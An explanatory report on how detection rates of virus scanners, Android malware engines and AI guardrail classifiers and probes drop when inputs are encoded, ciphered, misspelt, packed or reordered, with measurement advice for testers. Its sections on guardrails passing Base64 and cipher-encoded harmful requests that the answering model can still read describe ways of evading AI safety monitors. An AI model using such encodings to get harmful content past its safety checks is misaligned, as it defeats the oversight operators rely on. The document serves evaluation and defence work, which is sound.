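# Do classifier detection rates hold when inputs are cheaply and reversibly transformed?

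## What does a detection rate measure, and what counts as a transformation?

A detector is a program that takes an input and either flags it as harmful or lets it pass. Antivirus scanners do this with files, spam filters with mail, and safety classifiers with the requests people send to an AI system and the system's replies. Evaluators usually grade a detector by running it on a collection of items known to be harmful. The detection rate is the share of those items it flags, so flagging 99 out of 100 gives a rate of 99% on that collection.

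A detection rate covers items in the form the testers submitted. A sender can often use free software to change a harmful item's text or bytes within seconds, before sending it, so that it still has the same effect when received. In *Testing Malware Detectors*, Christodorescu and Jha (2004) gave three commercial virus scanners disguised copies of eight viruses that the scanners already recognised, and judged the scanners' resilience "very poor".

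### Scores, thresholds and test sets

Most detectors compute a score *s(x)* for an input *x*, which should be higher for harmful inputs, and flag the input if the score reaches a threshold *τ*. The simplest case is a virus scanner that searches files for a fixed sequence of instructions and scores 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Guardrail models, which are safety classifiers made by fine-tuning a language model, can give finer scores. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) describes a platform that takes the probability that the model's answer begins with the word "unsafe" and compares it with a threshold that the operator can set between 0 and 1. Many guardrail models print only the verdict, so a tester who wants a score has to recover it from the probability of the first word in the model's answer, as *TWGuard* (2026) does.

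Now take a test set with a group *H* of harmful items and a group *B* of harmless ones. Three rates follow:

- detection rate = the number of items in *H* with *s(x)* ≥ *τ*, divided by the size of *H*
- miss rate = 1 − detection rate
- false alarm rate = the number of items in *B* with *s(x)* ≥ *τ*, divided by the size of *B*

Papers also call the detection rate the hit rate, the recall or the true-positive rate, and the false alarm rate the false-positive rate.

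Lowering *τ* can raise the detection rate and the false alarm rate but can't reduce either. A detector that flags everything detects 100% of harmful inputs, so a detection rate means little without the corresponding false alarm rate. Engineers call the pair an operating point, which *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) defines as the two rates at one frozen threshold. Operators generally want a very low false alarm rate because harmless inputs far outnumber harmful ones. Suppose one input in a thousand is harmful, and a detector has a 99% detection rate and a 1% false alarm rate. Out of a million inputs, it flags 990 harmful ones and 9,990 harmless ones, so about nine in ten of its flags are wrong.

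Some detectors cannot run at such a strict setting. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) examined a guardrail model that writes out its reasoning before its verdict and found that 99.8% of its scores were at zero or one. That leaves almost no room to adjust the threshold, and when false alarms were limited to 1%, the model kept only about a tenth of its detection rate.

The size of a measured loss also depends on the operating point. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) tested a probe, a small classifier that works on a language model's internal activations, on messages with about three ordinary typing slips each. The slips lowered the detection rate from 97.4% to 85.4% at a false alarm rate of 1%, but only from 99.5% to 96.7% at a false alarm rate of 5%. A common summary that ignores thresholds, the probability that a random harmful item scores above a random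 harmless one, fell only from 0.998 to 0.9925. A reader shown only that summary would conclude that typing slips hardly matter, even though the miss rate at the 1% false alarm rate rose from 2.6% to 14.6%.

Each of these rates also depends on its test set. Christodorescu and Jha define a virus detector as a function from programs to two labels, malicious and benign. Because the set of possible programs is infinite and any test set is finite, they define each rate "with respect to a given test set". In *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), Meta's guardrail model Llama Guard 3 8B flagged 85% of one collection of policy violations, with 9% false alarms. On AgentDojo, a collection of malicious instructions planted in the material that an AI agent works with, it flagged 54%, with 10% false alarms. Nothing in either collection had been disguised. The second rate was lower because AgentDojo contains a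 different kind of harm from the one Meta had trained the model to flag.

Detection rates are also subject to ordinary sampling error. If a tester draws 100 harmful items at random from a larger population and the detector flags 99, the usual 95% confidence interval for the rate in that population runs from about 94.6% to just under 100%. This interval assumes random sampling, so it doesn't apply to inputs from a sender who picks a disguise because it works.

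### Cheap, reversible, and intact for the reader

A transformation *t* turns an item *x* into another item *t(x)*. The transformations that matter for a detection rate take little effort or computation, are reversible or nearly so, and preserve whatever matters to the intended reader. The intended reader is whatever acts on the item after the detector has passed it: a computer that runs a file, a person who opens an email, or a language model that answers a request. Many other transformations would change a detector's verdict but are harmless, such as deleting the harmful part of a message.

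Four harmless examples show the range.

**Encoding.** Someone writes a lunch invitation in Morse code. Anyone with the code table can decode it letter by letter, losing only the capitalization.

**Respelling.** Someone types "tomorow" for "tomorrow". Most people will read straight past it.

**Renaming or reordering code.** In a program that adds up a shopping bill, a programmer renames the variable "total" to "umbrella", or swaps the two lines that set the prices of bread and milk. The bill stays the same because the variable's name doesn't affect the sum and neither price depends on the other.

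To **pack** a calculator program, a programmer compresses it and attaches a short routine that unpacks it at launch, much like a self-extracting archive. The packed file has little in common with the original, but it opens the same calculator.

This report considers both how much effort a transformation takes the sender and how large the result is. Christodorescu and Jha's software automatically produced between 31 and 5,592 variants of each virus. Depending on the virus, the average variant ranged from slightly smaller than the original to a little over twice its size, and they concluded that the variants could spread just as easily as the originals.

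Reversibility comes in degrees. A cipher has an exact inverse, a procedure that returns *x* when given *t(x)*, whereas translating a French sentence back into English gives roughly the same sense in other words. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tested language models on requests in 20 altered styles. Before judging the replies, its test procedure used exact inverses to undo four ciphers, but it had to use a translation model for five other languages. Renaming variables in code is an intermediate case, because the old names are lost unless someone kept a list, but the program runs the same without them.

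The requirement that the intended reader can still use the content is separate from reversibility. A message encrypted with a strong cipher is perfectly reversible but useless to a recipient without the key. How similar the new item looks to the old one is a poor measure of whether it meets this requirement. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, illustrate this with a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match past an automatic copyright filter. The viewers want the pirate to succeed, so they will tolerate odd cropping or footage of somebody's television screen as long as they can follow the fight. The sender therefore has to preserve the content but loses nothing by changing it visibly.

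Gilmer and colleagues also distinguish a sender who must get one particular item through from a sender who can use any item that carries the right payload. Testing transformed copies of a fixed collection measures the first situation. A spammer willing to write an entirely new advertisement has more freedom than any such test allows.

The requirement can be stated precisely for programs. Christodorescu and Jha require the transformed program to produce, for every input, every output of the original, though it may also do extra things. For text, the best available test is a judgement about meaning. David and colleagues call an edit intent-preserving if a human reader would take both versions to express the same wish, and behaviour-preserving if the language model's response stays the same. They chose the first as their standard, and a language model acting as judge confirmed it for 94.6% of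 the pairs they checked. The remaining few per cent are a reason for some caution about any detection rate measured on transformed text, since a detector hasn't really failed if the message it passes no longer asks for the harmful thing.

Paraphrase is a borderline case. Language models have made it easy, but it has no inverse, and whether the meaning survives is a matter of opinion. For *On Guardrail Models’ Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*, Bassani and Sanchez (2025) of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre wrote veiled versions of unsafe prompts by hand because they found that automatic methods often altered the meaning.

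Added text is borderline for a different reason. Deleting it restores the original exactly, but surrounding text can change what a passage means. A threat quoted in a court report, for example, is no longer a threat. This is less of a problem with programs, because a tester can insert instructions that provably do nothing. Christodorescu and Jha treat even a whole host program wrapped around a virus as another disguise. With language, even harmless surrounding text can change a classifier's verdict. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) put documents around requests, as systems do when they look up background material for a language model, and guardrail models' verdicts on those requests flipped in 10.9% of cases on average. Some flips corrected a wrong verdict, but most turned a right verdict into a wrong one. Bassani and Sanchez count rewritings of the prompt itself as mutations and added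 text meant to fool the model as attacks. This distinction seems sensible because it makes clear what a figure refers to.

### Three rates for one set of transformations

Let *T* be a set of transformations that includes leaving the item unchanged. For one detector, one threshold and one group of harmful items, a tester can report three quantities:

- the rate on unchanged items: the share of items *x* that the detector flags
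- the rate under a single transformation *t*: the share for which it flags *t(x)*, with one such rate for each *t* in *T*
- the worst-case rate: the share for which it flags *t(x)* under every *t* in *T*

The worst-case detection rate can't exceed the lowest rate under any single transformation, because an item counts towards it only if the detector flags that item under every transformation in *T*. The worst-case rate also has a lower bound. Each item that doesn't count is missed under at least one transformation, so the worst-case miss rate is at most the sum of the miss rates under the individual transformations.

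In a toy example, a detector flags all 100 items in a collection when they are unchanged, and each of three transformations hides 10 of them. The detection rate under each transformation is 90%. The worst-case rate depends on which items they hide. It is 90% if all three hide the same 10 items and 70% if they hide 30 different ones.

| Pattern of hidden items | Items that at least one transformation hides | Worst-case rate |
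|---|---|---|
| All three hide the same 10 | 10 | 90% |
| All three hide a shared 5, and each hides 5 others of its own | 20 | 80% |
| Each hides 10 different items | 30 | 70% |

If the three transformations acted independently, the expected worst-case rate would be 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. The single rates are identical in every row, so the worst-case rate can't be calculated from them alone. The tester has to keep the verdict for each item under each transformation. The gap between the single rates and the worst-case rate can also widen as more transformations are added. If ten transformations each hid a different tenth of the collection, the worst-case rate would fall to zero while each single rate stayed at 90%.

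In practice, the misses under different transformations tend to overlap partly. In Bassani and Sanchez's tests, Llama Guard 3 8B missed between 6% and 13% of 100 unsafe prompts under each of five kinds of typing error, and 20% when they chose the most damaging kind for each prompt. If the five sets of misses had not overlapped, the combined figure would have been 47%.

The relevant rate depends on what the sender can do. A sender who applies the same transformation to everything faces the single rate for that transformation, and one who picks at random faces the average of the single rates. The worst-case rate applies to a sender who can try each version until one gets through, or test them beforehand on a copy of the detector. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, draw the same distinction for image classifiers, where the transformations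 are slight pixel changes or small rotations. They define an average error over the types of change and an error against an adversary who picks the worst type for each image. They show that the second error is never smaller than the first, and consider it the more natural measure for security. Later papers on image classifiers, including *RAMP* (2024), report the corresponding success rate as "union accuracy".

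A worst-case rate covers only the transformations in *T*, so it depends on how the tester draws up that list. A name such as "variable renaming" stands for thousands of distinct rewritings, one for each choice of new names. Christodorescu and Jha sampled these choices at random and averaged the results, which is reasonable for comparing scanners but gives a higher detection rate than searching for a choice that evades the scanner. Any worst-case rate computed from a sample of variants is therefore an upper limit on the worst-case rate over all of them.

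The other is combination. Tramèr and Boneh prove, for a simple linear classifier in a statistical model, that mixing a reduced amount of pixel noise with a reduced rotation can cause more errors than choosing freely between the full noise and the full rotation. Mixing two kinds of pixel noise has no such effect on the linear classifier, so combining transformations doesn't always help the sender. A tester who wants to cover combinations has to put them in *T* explicitly, and the list grows quickly. Three transformations, each used at most once and in any order, already make 15 sequences besides the unchanged item.

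## Why can a transformation change the verdict when the content is the same?

A detector and the intended reader receive the same bytes but extract content from them in different ways. A transformation changes the verdict when it disrupts the detector's method but not the reader's. If someone sends the lunch invitation in Morse code, a friend with the code table can read it, but a filter that searches for the word "lunch" finds only dots and dashes.

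### Two reconstructions of one message

Security researchers described this problem for computer networks in the 1990s. A network intrusion detection system examines copies of the traffic going to an organisation's computers and raises an alarm when it detects an attack. Computers send long messages in small pieces called packets, which can arrive damaged or out of order, so the receiving machine sorts them and rebuilds the message. The detection system has to rebuild it too, and usually searches the result for character sequences known from earlier attacks.

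Ptacek and Newsham (1998), in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, pointed out that the monitor's reconstruction of traffic can differ from the target's. A packet matters because of how the receiving machine behaves after processing it, and the monitor can only predict that behaviour. Operating systems differ in how they treat faulty or overlapping packets. The monitor also often sits at a different point in the network, so it may record a packet that never reaches the target.

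As an analogy, suppose someone posts a letter on numbered postcards, with a few words on each, and a clerk copies the cards before passing them on. If the clerk copies cards with torn corners but the recipient throws them away, a torn card with the word "not" on it can reverse the meaning of the clerk's copy. If the clerk skips torn cards but the recipient keeps them, the clerk's copy lacks words that the recipient has read. Ptacek and Newsham call the first case insertion and the second evasion.

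Making the monitor stricter reduces insertion but creates more opportunities for evasion. No fixed level of strictness is correct, because the monitor should treat packets the way its particular target does. Some mismatches between the two are mistakes in the monitor that its makers can fix, such as failing to check whether a packet is damaged. Others remain even in a carefully built monitor. *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service* calls a problem "ambiguous" if the monitor needs a second source of information to draw an important conclusion about a packet. Knowing the target's operating system is often enough, but a machine that has run out of memory discards packets it would normally accept, and the monitor has no easy way to find out.

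Ptacek and Newsham tested four of the most popular intrusion detection systems of the time and found all four vulnerable to both insertion and evasion. Those results are almost three decades old and don't describe current products, but the argument applies to any detector that has to predict how a different system will interpret an input.

### How a classifier loses the words it learned

A program called a tokeniser cuts a language model's input into tokens, usually words or parts of words, and replaces each one with a number from a fixed list. During training, the model learns what combinations of these numbers tend to mean. A common word is often a single token, but a misspelt or encoded copy usually becomes several tokens with different numbers. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) describes a "representational mismatch" between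 most encryption schemes, which work on characters or blocks, and language models, which learn mainly from words and word pieces.

Base64 is a simple encoding that can thoroughly hide a word. It is a standard way to write any data with 64 ordinary characters, and email programs use it for attachments. The encoder joins the 8-bit codes of the letters into one row of bits, cuts the row every 6 bits, and writes each piece as one character. Half of the characters therefore mix bits from two neighbouring letters, and the same word can be encoded in three different ways depending on where in the message it starts.

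A toy classifier for cooking recipes might add 2 points for "oven", 2 for "teaspoon" and 1 for "simmer", and flag any text that reaches 3 points. A recipe with all three words scores 5. The same recipe in Base64 scores 0, and so does a bus timetable in Base64. The scoring still works for recipes in plain text, but the encoded recipe no longer contains the words it depends on.

Whatever scoring rule a detector uses, if it extracts nothing from encoded text that separates harmful items from harmless ones, both groups have the same distribution of scores. The detection rate on encoded items then equals the false alarm rate on them at every threshold, so adjusting the threshold to catch more harmful items flags harmless ones at the same higher rate.

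A guardrail model is less literal than the toy classifier. Developers build it from a language model that may have learned Morse code or Base64 from its training text, so it may be able to recover some of the content. How much it can recover depends on the base model, which operators have a reason to keep small because the classifier adds cost and delay to every message.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Unread or Unenforced?*, asked two small models to write out the original text of prompts in 19 reversible encodings. Llama 3.1 8B, the base model for Meta's guardrail Llama Guard 3 8B, recovered nothing in 12 of the encodings. Mistral 7B, the base model for the guardrail WildGuard, recovered nothing in 14. The guardrail models only return verdicts, so the researchers couldn't test them the same way and had to assume that fine-tuning had not changed their ability to decode the prompts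 much.

### Who can read the input

In what follows, a system reads an input if it recovers enough of the content to act on it. There are four combinations:

| Detector | Intended reader | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reads | Reads | The detector has a fair chance of flagging the item |
| Does not read | Does not read | The detector can't judge the item, but the item does little harm |
| Does not read | Reads | The harmful item gets through in working order |
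| Reads | Does not read | The detector may flag an item that would have had no effect |

The loss that matters for safety is in the third row, and a low detection rate on transformed items doesn't show how many of the misses belong in that row. Suppose a tester encodes 100 harmful requests, the detector flags 10 of them, and the language model behind it can read only 40 of the 100. The miss rate is 90%, but only between 30 and 40 readable harmful requests get through, depending on how many of the 10 flagged requests were readable. To find the exact number, the tester has to record both the detector's verdict on each item and whether the intended reader recovered its content.

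Text under strong modern encryption is the clearest example of text that neither system can read, provided the key stays secret. Models struggle even to identify the algorithm, which is far easier than reading the message. Ibrahim and Salama (2026), in *ACTS A multi-tier benchmark evaluating LLM cipher identification under controlled blind conditions*, gave three commercial AI systems encrypted files without informative names and asked which of seven algorithms had produced them. The systems were right 30.8% of the time, compared with 14.3% for guessing.

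An item's row can depend on what counts as the intended reader. A language model that cannot decode a message unaided may be able to decode it with a tool that runs programs. A tester who examines the model without its tools would then put a dangerous item in the harmless row.

### A test of the scheme with probes

Probes allow a fairly direct test of this scheme. A probe works on the internal activations of the model that answers the request, so it relies on that model's interpretation of the text. If the model can't read a cipher, the probe should be unable to distinguish harmful messages from harmless ones written in it. If the model then learns the cipher, the unchanged probe should work again.

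He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, used uncoded conversations to train four kinds of probe on Llama 3.1 8B to recognise harmful requests about biology. They then tested the probes on messages in five ciphers that rearrange or replace individual characters. They chose ciphers that are uncommon in typical model training data.

The results are areas under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), the threshold-free measure also used in the test of typing slips. Guessing scores 50%, and ranking every harmful item above every harmless one scores 100%. The researchers' own probe design scored 99.90% on uncoded text. On the five ciphers, the four designs scored between 57% and 67%.

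The researchers then fine-tuned the language model on each cipher, using encoded ordinary conversations and lessons on encoding and decoding, but left the probes unchanged. AUROC rose to 96–99% for every combination of probe and cipher. Since only the model's ability to read the text had changed, this is strong evidence that the lack of that ability caused the original failure.

The remaining few points above 50% before the training could come from cruder differences that probes pick up, rather than from the model partly reading the ciphers. In Zhang and colleagues' test collection, the harmful prompts average 86 characters and the harmless ones 74, and ranking the prompts by length alone gives an AUROC of about 65%. Length may or may not explain the figure from He and colleagues, who used other data, but a score in the low sixties is weak evidence that the model read the ciphers.

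The recovery may also be less complete than it looks. The AUROC of the researchers' own design fell short of perfect by about 1.1 to 2.9 percentage points on the ciphers after training, roughly 11 to 29 times the 0.10-point shortfall on uncoded text. The typing slips that David and colleagues tested lowered AUROC much less, yet they reduced the detection rate by 12 points at a false alarm rate of 1%. He and colleagues did not report detection rates at a fixed false alarm rate for the ciphers, so the loss at a strict threshold is unknown. They also note that nobody in their experiment adapted the text to defeat the probes.

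A separate guardrail model would not benefit in the same way, because teaching the answering model a cipher doesn't change the guardrail model's weights. If the guardrail model couldn't read the cipher before, it still can't. The pair would move from the row where neither system reads the input to the row where only the intended reader does. He and colleagues did not test a separate classifier on the ciphers, but this conclusion follows from how the two systems are connected.

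### Reading the content without flagging it

The scheme so far assumes that a detector flags harmful content once it has read it. Zhang and colleagues tested this assumption on two guardrail models, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard. They ran 100 harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones on matching topics through both models in each of the 19 encodings. For the encodings that are true ciphers, neither model blocked more than 2 of the 100 harmful prompts.

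A guardrail model with a low blocking rate may have failed to recover the content, or it may have recovered the content and still returned "safe". The difference matters because more training on correct verdicts can help only if the content is present inside the model. To distinguish the two failures, the researchers trained a probe on each guardrail model's activations for ordinary text and applied it, without retraining, to the activations for encoded text.

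At first, a standard significance test suggested that the probe could find harmful content under 17 of the 19 encodings for Llama Guard 3 and 12 for WildGuard. Under one simple cipher, Llama Guard 3 seemed to recognise 77 of 100 prompts as harmful but blocked none of them. However, the model behind Llama Guard 3 couldn't decode that cipher at all, so the probe had probably responded to some surface feature of the text.

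The researchers controlled for prompt length, for encodings the base model couldn't decode, and for the probe possibly recognising prompts it had already seen. They also checked whether the sentence introducing the encoded text triggered the block by itself. Three encodings per guardrail model remained after these checks, and all three leave the words largely recognisable. For one of them, the probe found harmful content in about 8 of 100 prompts that Llama Guard 3 let through and about 7 of 100 that WildGuard let through. Depending on how the researchers split the data, these estimates ranged from 2 to 16 for Llama Guard 3 and from 2 to 14 for WildGuard.

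A guardrail model sometimes passes content that a probe can identify as harmful from the model's activations, although the effect is small where anyone has measured it. Zhang and colleagues list the ciphers as "unmeasured" because content could be present in a form that their probe doesn't detect. Their method also shows only that the information is present, not that the part of the model that produces the verdict could have used it.

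Both guardrail models seem to pass text that they can't read. They showed little sign of flagging text merely because it looks encoded. On the three surviving encodings, at most 1 in 100 harmful prompts were flagged for that reason. An operator could instead reject all unreadable text, which would block every harmless item along with every harmful one. That might be acceptable for a service whose users write only in plain English, but not for one whose users paste in code and data files. Another option is normalisation, which tries to make the text readable before the classifier sees it.

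### What an encoding costs the person who uses it

An encoding is useful to a sender only if the intended reader can follow it, so current models' ability to read encoded text limits which transformations are useful. *CipherBank* (2025) found a significant gap in deciphering ability between general chat models, such as GPT-4o, and models trained to reason at length, such as OpenAI's o1. All of these models are now well behind the leading ones.

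*Base64Bench*, a short side project, tested how well models encode and decode Base64 without extended reasoning or tools. The best two models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4, both from 2025, produced perfect results 75.9% and 73.7% of the time. A perfect-match score probably understates how much a model can understand. If a model decodes each character correctly 99.9% of the time and its errors are independent, it will reproduce a 300-character message perfectly only about 74% of the time. Most of the failed attempts would contain one or two wrong letters, which few readers would find a serious obstacle.

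Smaller models also do well on common encodings. As a control in a larger experiment, Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, gave Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash texts with messages in Base64 or hexadecimal, which writes each byte as two symbols, and told the models which rule to apply. Each model recovered at least 86 of the 87 Base64 messages and 53 to 55 of the 56 hexadecimal ones. These results aren't directly comparable with those of *Base64Bench*, which set different tasks, but they show that reading a familiar encoding no longer requires a developer's largest model.

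A model can decode a message more easily than it can reason well in the same encoding. *All Code, No Thought* tested up to 10 models on mathematics problems in 28 ciphers and found that accuracy can drop significantly when a model reasons in enciphered text, even if it can translate that text accurately into English. The loss can add up over a long task. If a model gets each step right 98% of the time in plain text and 90% of the time in a cipher, its chance of completing ten independent steps without error is about 82% in plain text and 35% in the cipher. A sender who needs a long and exact answer therefore loses more accuracy by using an unfamiliar encoding than one who needs a single fact. The loss may also be smaller when only the request is encoded and the model can translate it before reasoning in ordinary language.

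When an operator replaces the model that a detector protects, the new model may easily read a cipher that the old one couldn't. Harmful messages in that cipher then become dangerous, even though the detector and its measured detection rate haven't changed. A tester who dropped the cipher from the set *T* because the old model couldn't read it would have to put it back.

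## What happened when virus scanners were tested on disguised copies of known viruses?

Virus scanners of the early 2000s relied mainly on signatures, which are fixed sequences of instructions that the scanners searched for in files. In *Static Analysis of Executables to Detect Malicious Patterns*, Christodorescu and Jha give the example of the Chernobyl virus, whose versions 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4 differ mainly in the date on which they activate, so one signature catches all three. A signature fails when someone changes the instructions it covers. In some cases, Norton AntiVirus stopped detecting a virus after the researchers inserted instructions that do nothing. Scanner makers can write signatures that allow any number of such instructions between the others, but these signatures still won't match if the virus's instructions are in a different order.

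### Eight viruses and three scanners

Christodorescu and Jha's 2004 study used eight viruses, all short programs (417 to 7,003 bytes) written in Microsoft's Visual Basic language. It tested three scanners, Norton AntiVirus, Sophos Antivirus and McAfee Virus Scan, all with updated signature databases. Each scanner recognised every virus in its original form, so any later miss must have been caused by the disguise.

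Their software applied four transformations that leave a program's behaviour intact:

- garbage insertion, which adds lines whose results the program never uses
- code reordering, which moves lines around and adds jumps so that the computer still executes them in the original sequence
- variable renaming, with new names taken from a dictionary
- hexadecimal encoding of part of the program, with an added routine to decode it at launch

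Some viruses yielded far fewer variants than others, partly because a program with few variables allows few renamings. Certification laboratories of the time would not have seen the effect of the disguises, because they tested scanners on the versions in circulation.

The table gives miss rates for four of the viruses, averaged over the four transformations. The brackets show how much of the virus each scanner's signature covered.

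| Virus | Norton | Sophos | McAfee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna Kournikova | 12% (3% of the virus) | 12% (41%) | 75% (all of it) |
| Melissa | 87% (all of it) | 100% (all of it) | 5% (23%) |
| Lucky2 | 85% (6%) | 100% (all of it) | 53% (22%) |
| Yovp | 56% (7%) | 100% (all of it) | 38% (20%) |

Sophos missed every variant of three viruses. McAfee missed only 5% of the Melissa variants but 75% of the Anna Kournikova variants. Each scanner missed at least some variants of all four viruses in the table, so all three scanners have a detection rate of zero by the stricter worst-case measure.

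To find out what each scanner was searching for, the researchers encoded different parts of a virus and noted when the scanner stopped recognising it. In five of the twelve cases in the table, they could not isolate any particular lines and concluded that the scanner used the whole virus as its signature. The miss rate averages 92% in those five cases, compared with 37% in the other seven. Christodorescu and Jha explain that a whole-virus signature causes few false alarms, because a harmless program will almost never match it, but misses variants, because even a slight change to the virus breaks the match.

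Signature length doesn't fully explain the differences in detection. Norton relied on a single line for both Anna Kournikova and Lucky2, yet it missed 12% of the variants of one and 85% of the other. The researchers suspected that the scanners mixed exact and looser techniques, but wanted more data before saying which ones.

Reordering and encoding caused far more misses than renaming and garbage insertion, although Norton handled reordering well. McAfee caught almost all the renamed variants. The researchers expected encoding to be difficult, because a scanner has to run or simulate a program to see what the encoded part contains. Reordering is much easier to undo, since a scanner only has to follow the jumps. The researchers concluded that the scanners were built on the wrong assumption that a virus's lines run in the order they appear in the file. Some signatures were also case-sensitive,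 so changing one letter of a keyword to lower case hid the virus from certain scanners, even though Visual Basic ignores case.

The study reports no false alarm rates because the researchers tested only malicious programs. They did encounter one false alarm by accident, when they saved a draft of the paper that included their table of signatures. The antivirus program on one author's computer identified that part of the document as infected and quarantined it.

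Christodorescu and Jha warned readers not to use the results to compare the three products, since the tests did not fully assess any of them. The table supports their warning. McAfee has the lowest miss rate on three of the four viruses and the highest on the fourth, so its rank depends on which viruses a tester picks.

### The same test on phones

Morales, Clarke and Deng, in *Testing and Evaluation of Virus Detectors for Handheld Devices*, adapted the method to a Pocket PC, a handheld computer with an early mobile version of Windows. Only two viruses were known for that system at the time, and the researchers could get only one to run. They made ten modified copies of it, ran each copy to confirm that it still infected the device, and scanned each one with four antivirus products.

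The products failed 17 of the 40 tests, or 42.5%. In four of those failures, the products detected a compressed copy but could not delete it, so they missed the virus in only 13 tests, or 32.5%. As in the earlier study, renaming had little effect, and no product missed a copy with renamed labels. All four products missed a copy with filler inserted at five places. The percentages are rough because the tests used a single virus and only one or two copies for most kinds of change, but they suggest that the makers of phone scanners had started again with simple signatures.

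Most later tests used Android apps. *Testing Android Malware Detectors Against Code Obfuscation* (Dalla Preda and Maggi, 2017) reviews several of them. In 2011, a test system named ADAM produced 1,484 variants of 222 malicious apps, with one transformation per variant. The scanners detected 93.78% of the originals on average. That fell to 82.29% after the most damaging form of repackaging, which changes the app file but not the program's instructions, and to 50.95% after the most damaging rewriting of the instructions. Another system, DroidChameleon, combined transformations, and its developers found that they needed at most two to defeat detection.

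Dalla Preda and Maggi considered the methods in these studies more valuable than the results, which go out of date as scanners receive new signatures. Their own system applies transformations one after another in a fixed order until a scanner fails, then reports the shortest sequence that caused the failure. The sequence is more useful to a scanner's makers than a percentage because it identifies the disguise that broke the signature.

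An average can also hide large differences between products. In *DroidMorph*, Alam, Abideen and Saleem (2021) made more than 1,700 variants from seven families of Android malware, using software that renames parts of an app and alters the structure of its code. They then tested 17 products on the variants. The average detection rate was between 51% and 59%, depending on the kind of change, but hardly any product scored near that. Nine products detected more than 80% of the variants under every kind of change, and most of those nine detected all of them. Six products detected nothing, and the other two detected some variants under one or two kinds of change.

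The authors conclude that eight of the 17 products could not detect any of the altered apps, which slightly overstates the results in their table. More seriously, they give no detection rates for the original apps, so a product that scored zero may have stopped detecting the malware after the changes or may never have detected it. Christodorescu and Jha avoided this ambiguity by including only viruses that all three scanners already detected.

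### Separating the disguise from its side effects

Android apps have a digital signature, unrelated to virus signatures, made with the developer's certificate. Any change to an app invalidates this signature, so a tester has to sign the altered app again with a different certificate. A scanner may then miss the app because of the new certificate or the changed file rather than the disguise.

Meng, Wang and colleagues measured these effects separately in *Measuring and Explaining the Effects of Android App Transformations* (2025). They made about 179,000 transformed versions of 23,184 apps, some malicious and some harmless. They submitted these to VirusTotal, a website that runs each uploaded file through more than 70 antivirus engines, and collected 971,000 reports.

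Signing an app again, with no deliberate change to its code, turned about a quarter of the engines' malware verdicts into passes. The share varied widely between engines. ESET's engine dropped 0.2% or 0.3% of its malware verdicts, depending on the certificate, while VBA32 dropped 78.6%. A high share suggests that an engine relies heavily on an exact fingerprint of the file. Alibaba's engine dropped 2.1% when the researchers used a publicly available certificate, but 97.7% when they used one they had just created, so it seems to use the certificate as a major clue.

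When VirusTotal analysed the apps again later, the share of lost verdicts had fallen from 25.4% to 12.8% for the public certificate, but only from 24.2% to 23.3% for the new certificates. The detection rate for disguised malware can therefore depend on whether the tester checks on the first day or after the engines have had time to update.

Removing the certificate altogether made the engines drop even more malware verdicts, 31.4% on average. Some of those changes were reasonable, because an unsigned app can do no damage if Android won't install it, and normally it won't. Zoner's engine dropped 90.4% of its malware verdicts for unsigned apps but only about a quarter for apps with a replacement certificate. The researchers infer that the engine first checks whether a phone could install the app. If so, counting all of its dropped verdicts for unsigned apps as misses would penalise it for correctly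 ruling out apps that a phone would not normally install.

These results cast some doubt on earlier Android studies. If a tester rewrites an app's code and signs the app again, the fair comparison is with a copy that has only the new signature. Otherwise the measured loss in detection includes the effects of both the rewriting and the new signature, and for an engine like VBA32 the signature alone could account for most of the loss.

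VirusTotal is an imperfect substitute for the products people install. According to Dalla Preda and Maggi, the site's operators advise against using it to compare products, since it runs command-line versions of desktop engines and, for mobile products, uses only their signatures. Meng and colleagues point to earlier research in which the online engines performed as well as the desktop versions or better. Still, their figures are for the engines on VirusTotal and may not match what a phone owner would experience.

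### Malware or just packed?

Android developers also pack legitimate apps, usually by encrypting the code, to protect them from copying and tampering. A packed app therefore isn't necessarily suspicious, and a scanner that can't unpack it has no good way to judge its contents.

Meng and colleagues packed 15,595 apps and found that engines handled this problem in opposite ways. The table compares the effect of packing with that of a new signature alone.

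| Engine | Change in verdict | After packing | After signing again only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | Malicious to harmless | 99.3% | 6.6% |
| Alibaba | Malicious to harmless | 99.9% | 97.7% |
| ESET | Harmless to malicious | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| K7GW | Harmless to malicious | 100% | 36.0% |

Packing hid nearly all the malware from Tencent's engine. Detections by Alibaba's engine fell by just as much, but almost all of that drop came from the new signature. The ESET and K7GW engines instead flagged practically every harmless app once it was packed. Many engines returned labels that identified the app only as packed or encrypted.

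The ESET and K7GW engines flag nearly every packed app, harmful or not. A test that used only packed malware would make them look excellent, so a tester can discover the false alarms only by packing harmless apps as well.

The two engines that Meng and colleagues identify as based on machine learning were also unreliable on packed apps. After packing, MAX dropped 95.6% of its malware verdicts, and Trustlook flagged 77.3% of the apps it had previously passed. The researchers suggest that MAX relies on features of the code, which packing conceals, while Trustlook also uses files that remain readable. But Trustlook flagged even more harmless apps, 86.9%, when the researchers re-signed them without packing them. For apps signed with the public certificate, about nine in ten of Trustlook's new alarms carried a label that refers to a debugging key. Trustlook was probably reacting more to the certificate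 than to the packing.

One exception was Ikarus, which recognised every packed sample from the BaseBridge malware family because the packing software had left the harmful file unencrypted in another folder. Ikarus missed the harmful file in a different family, apparently because it didn't scan the folder containing it.

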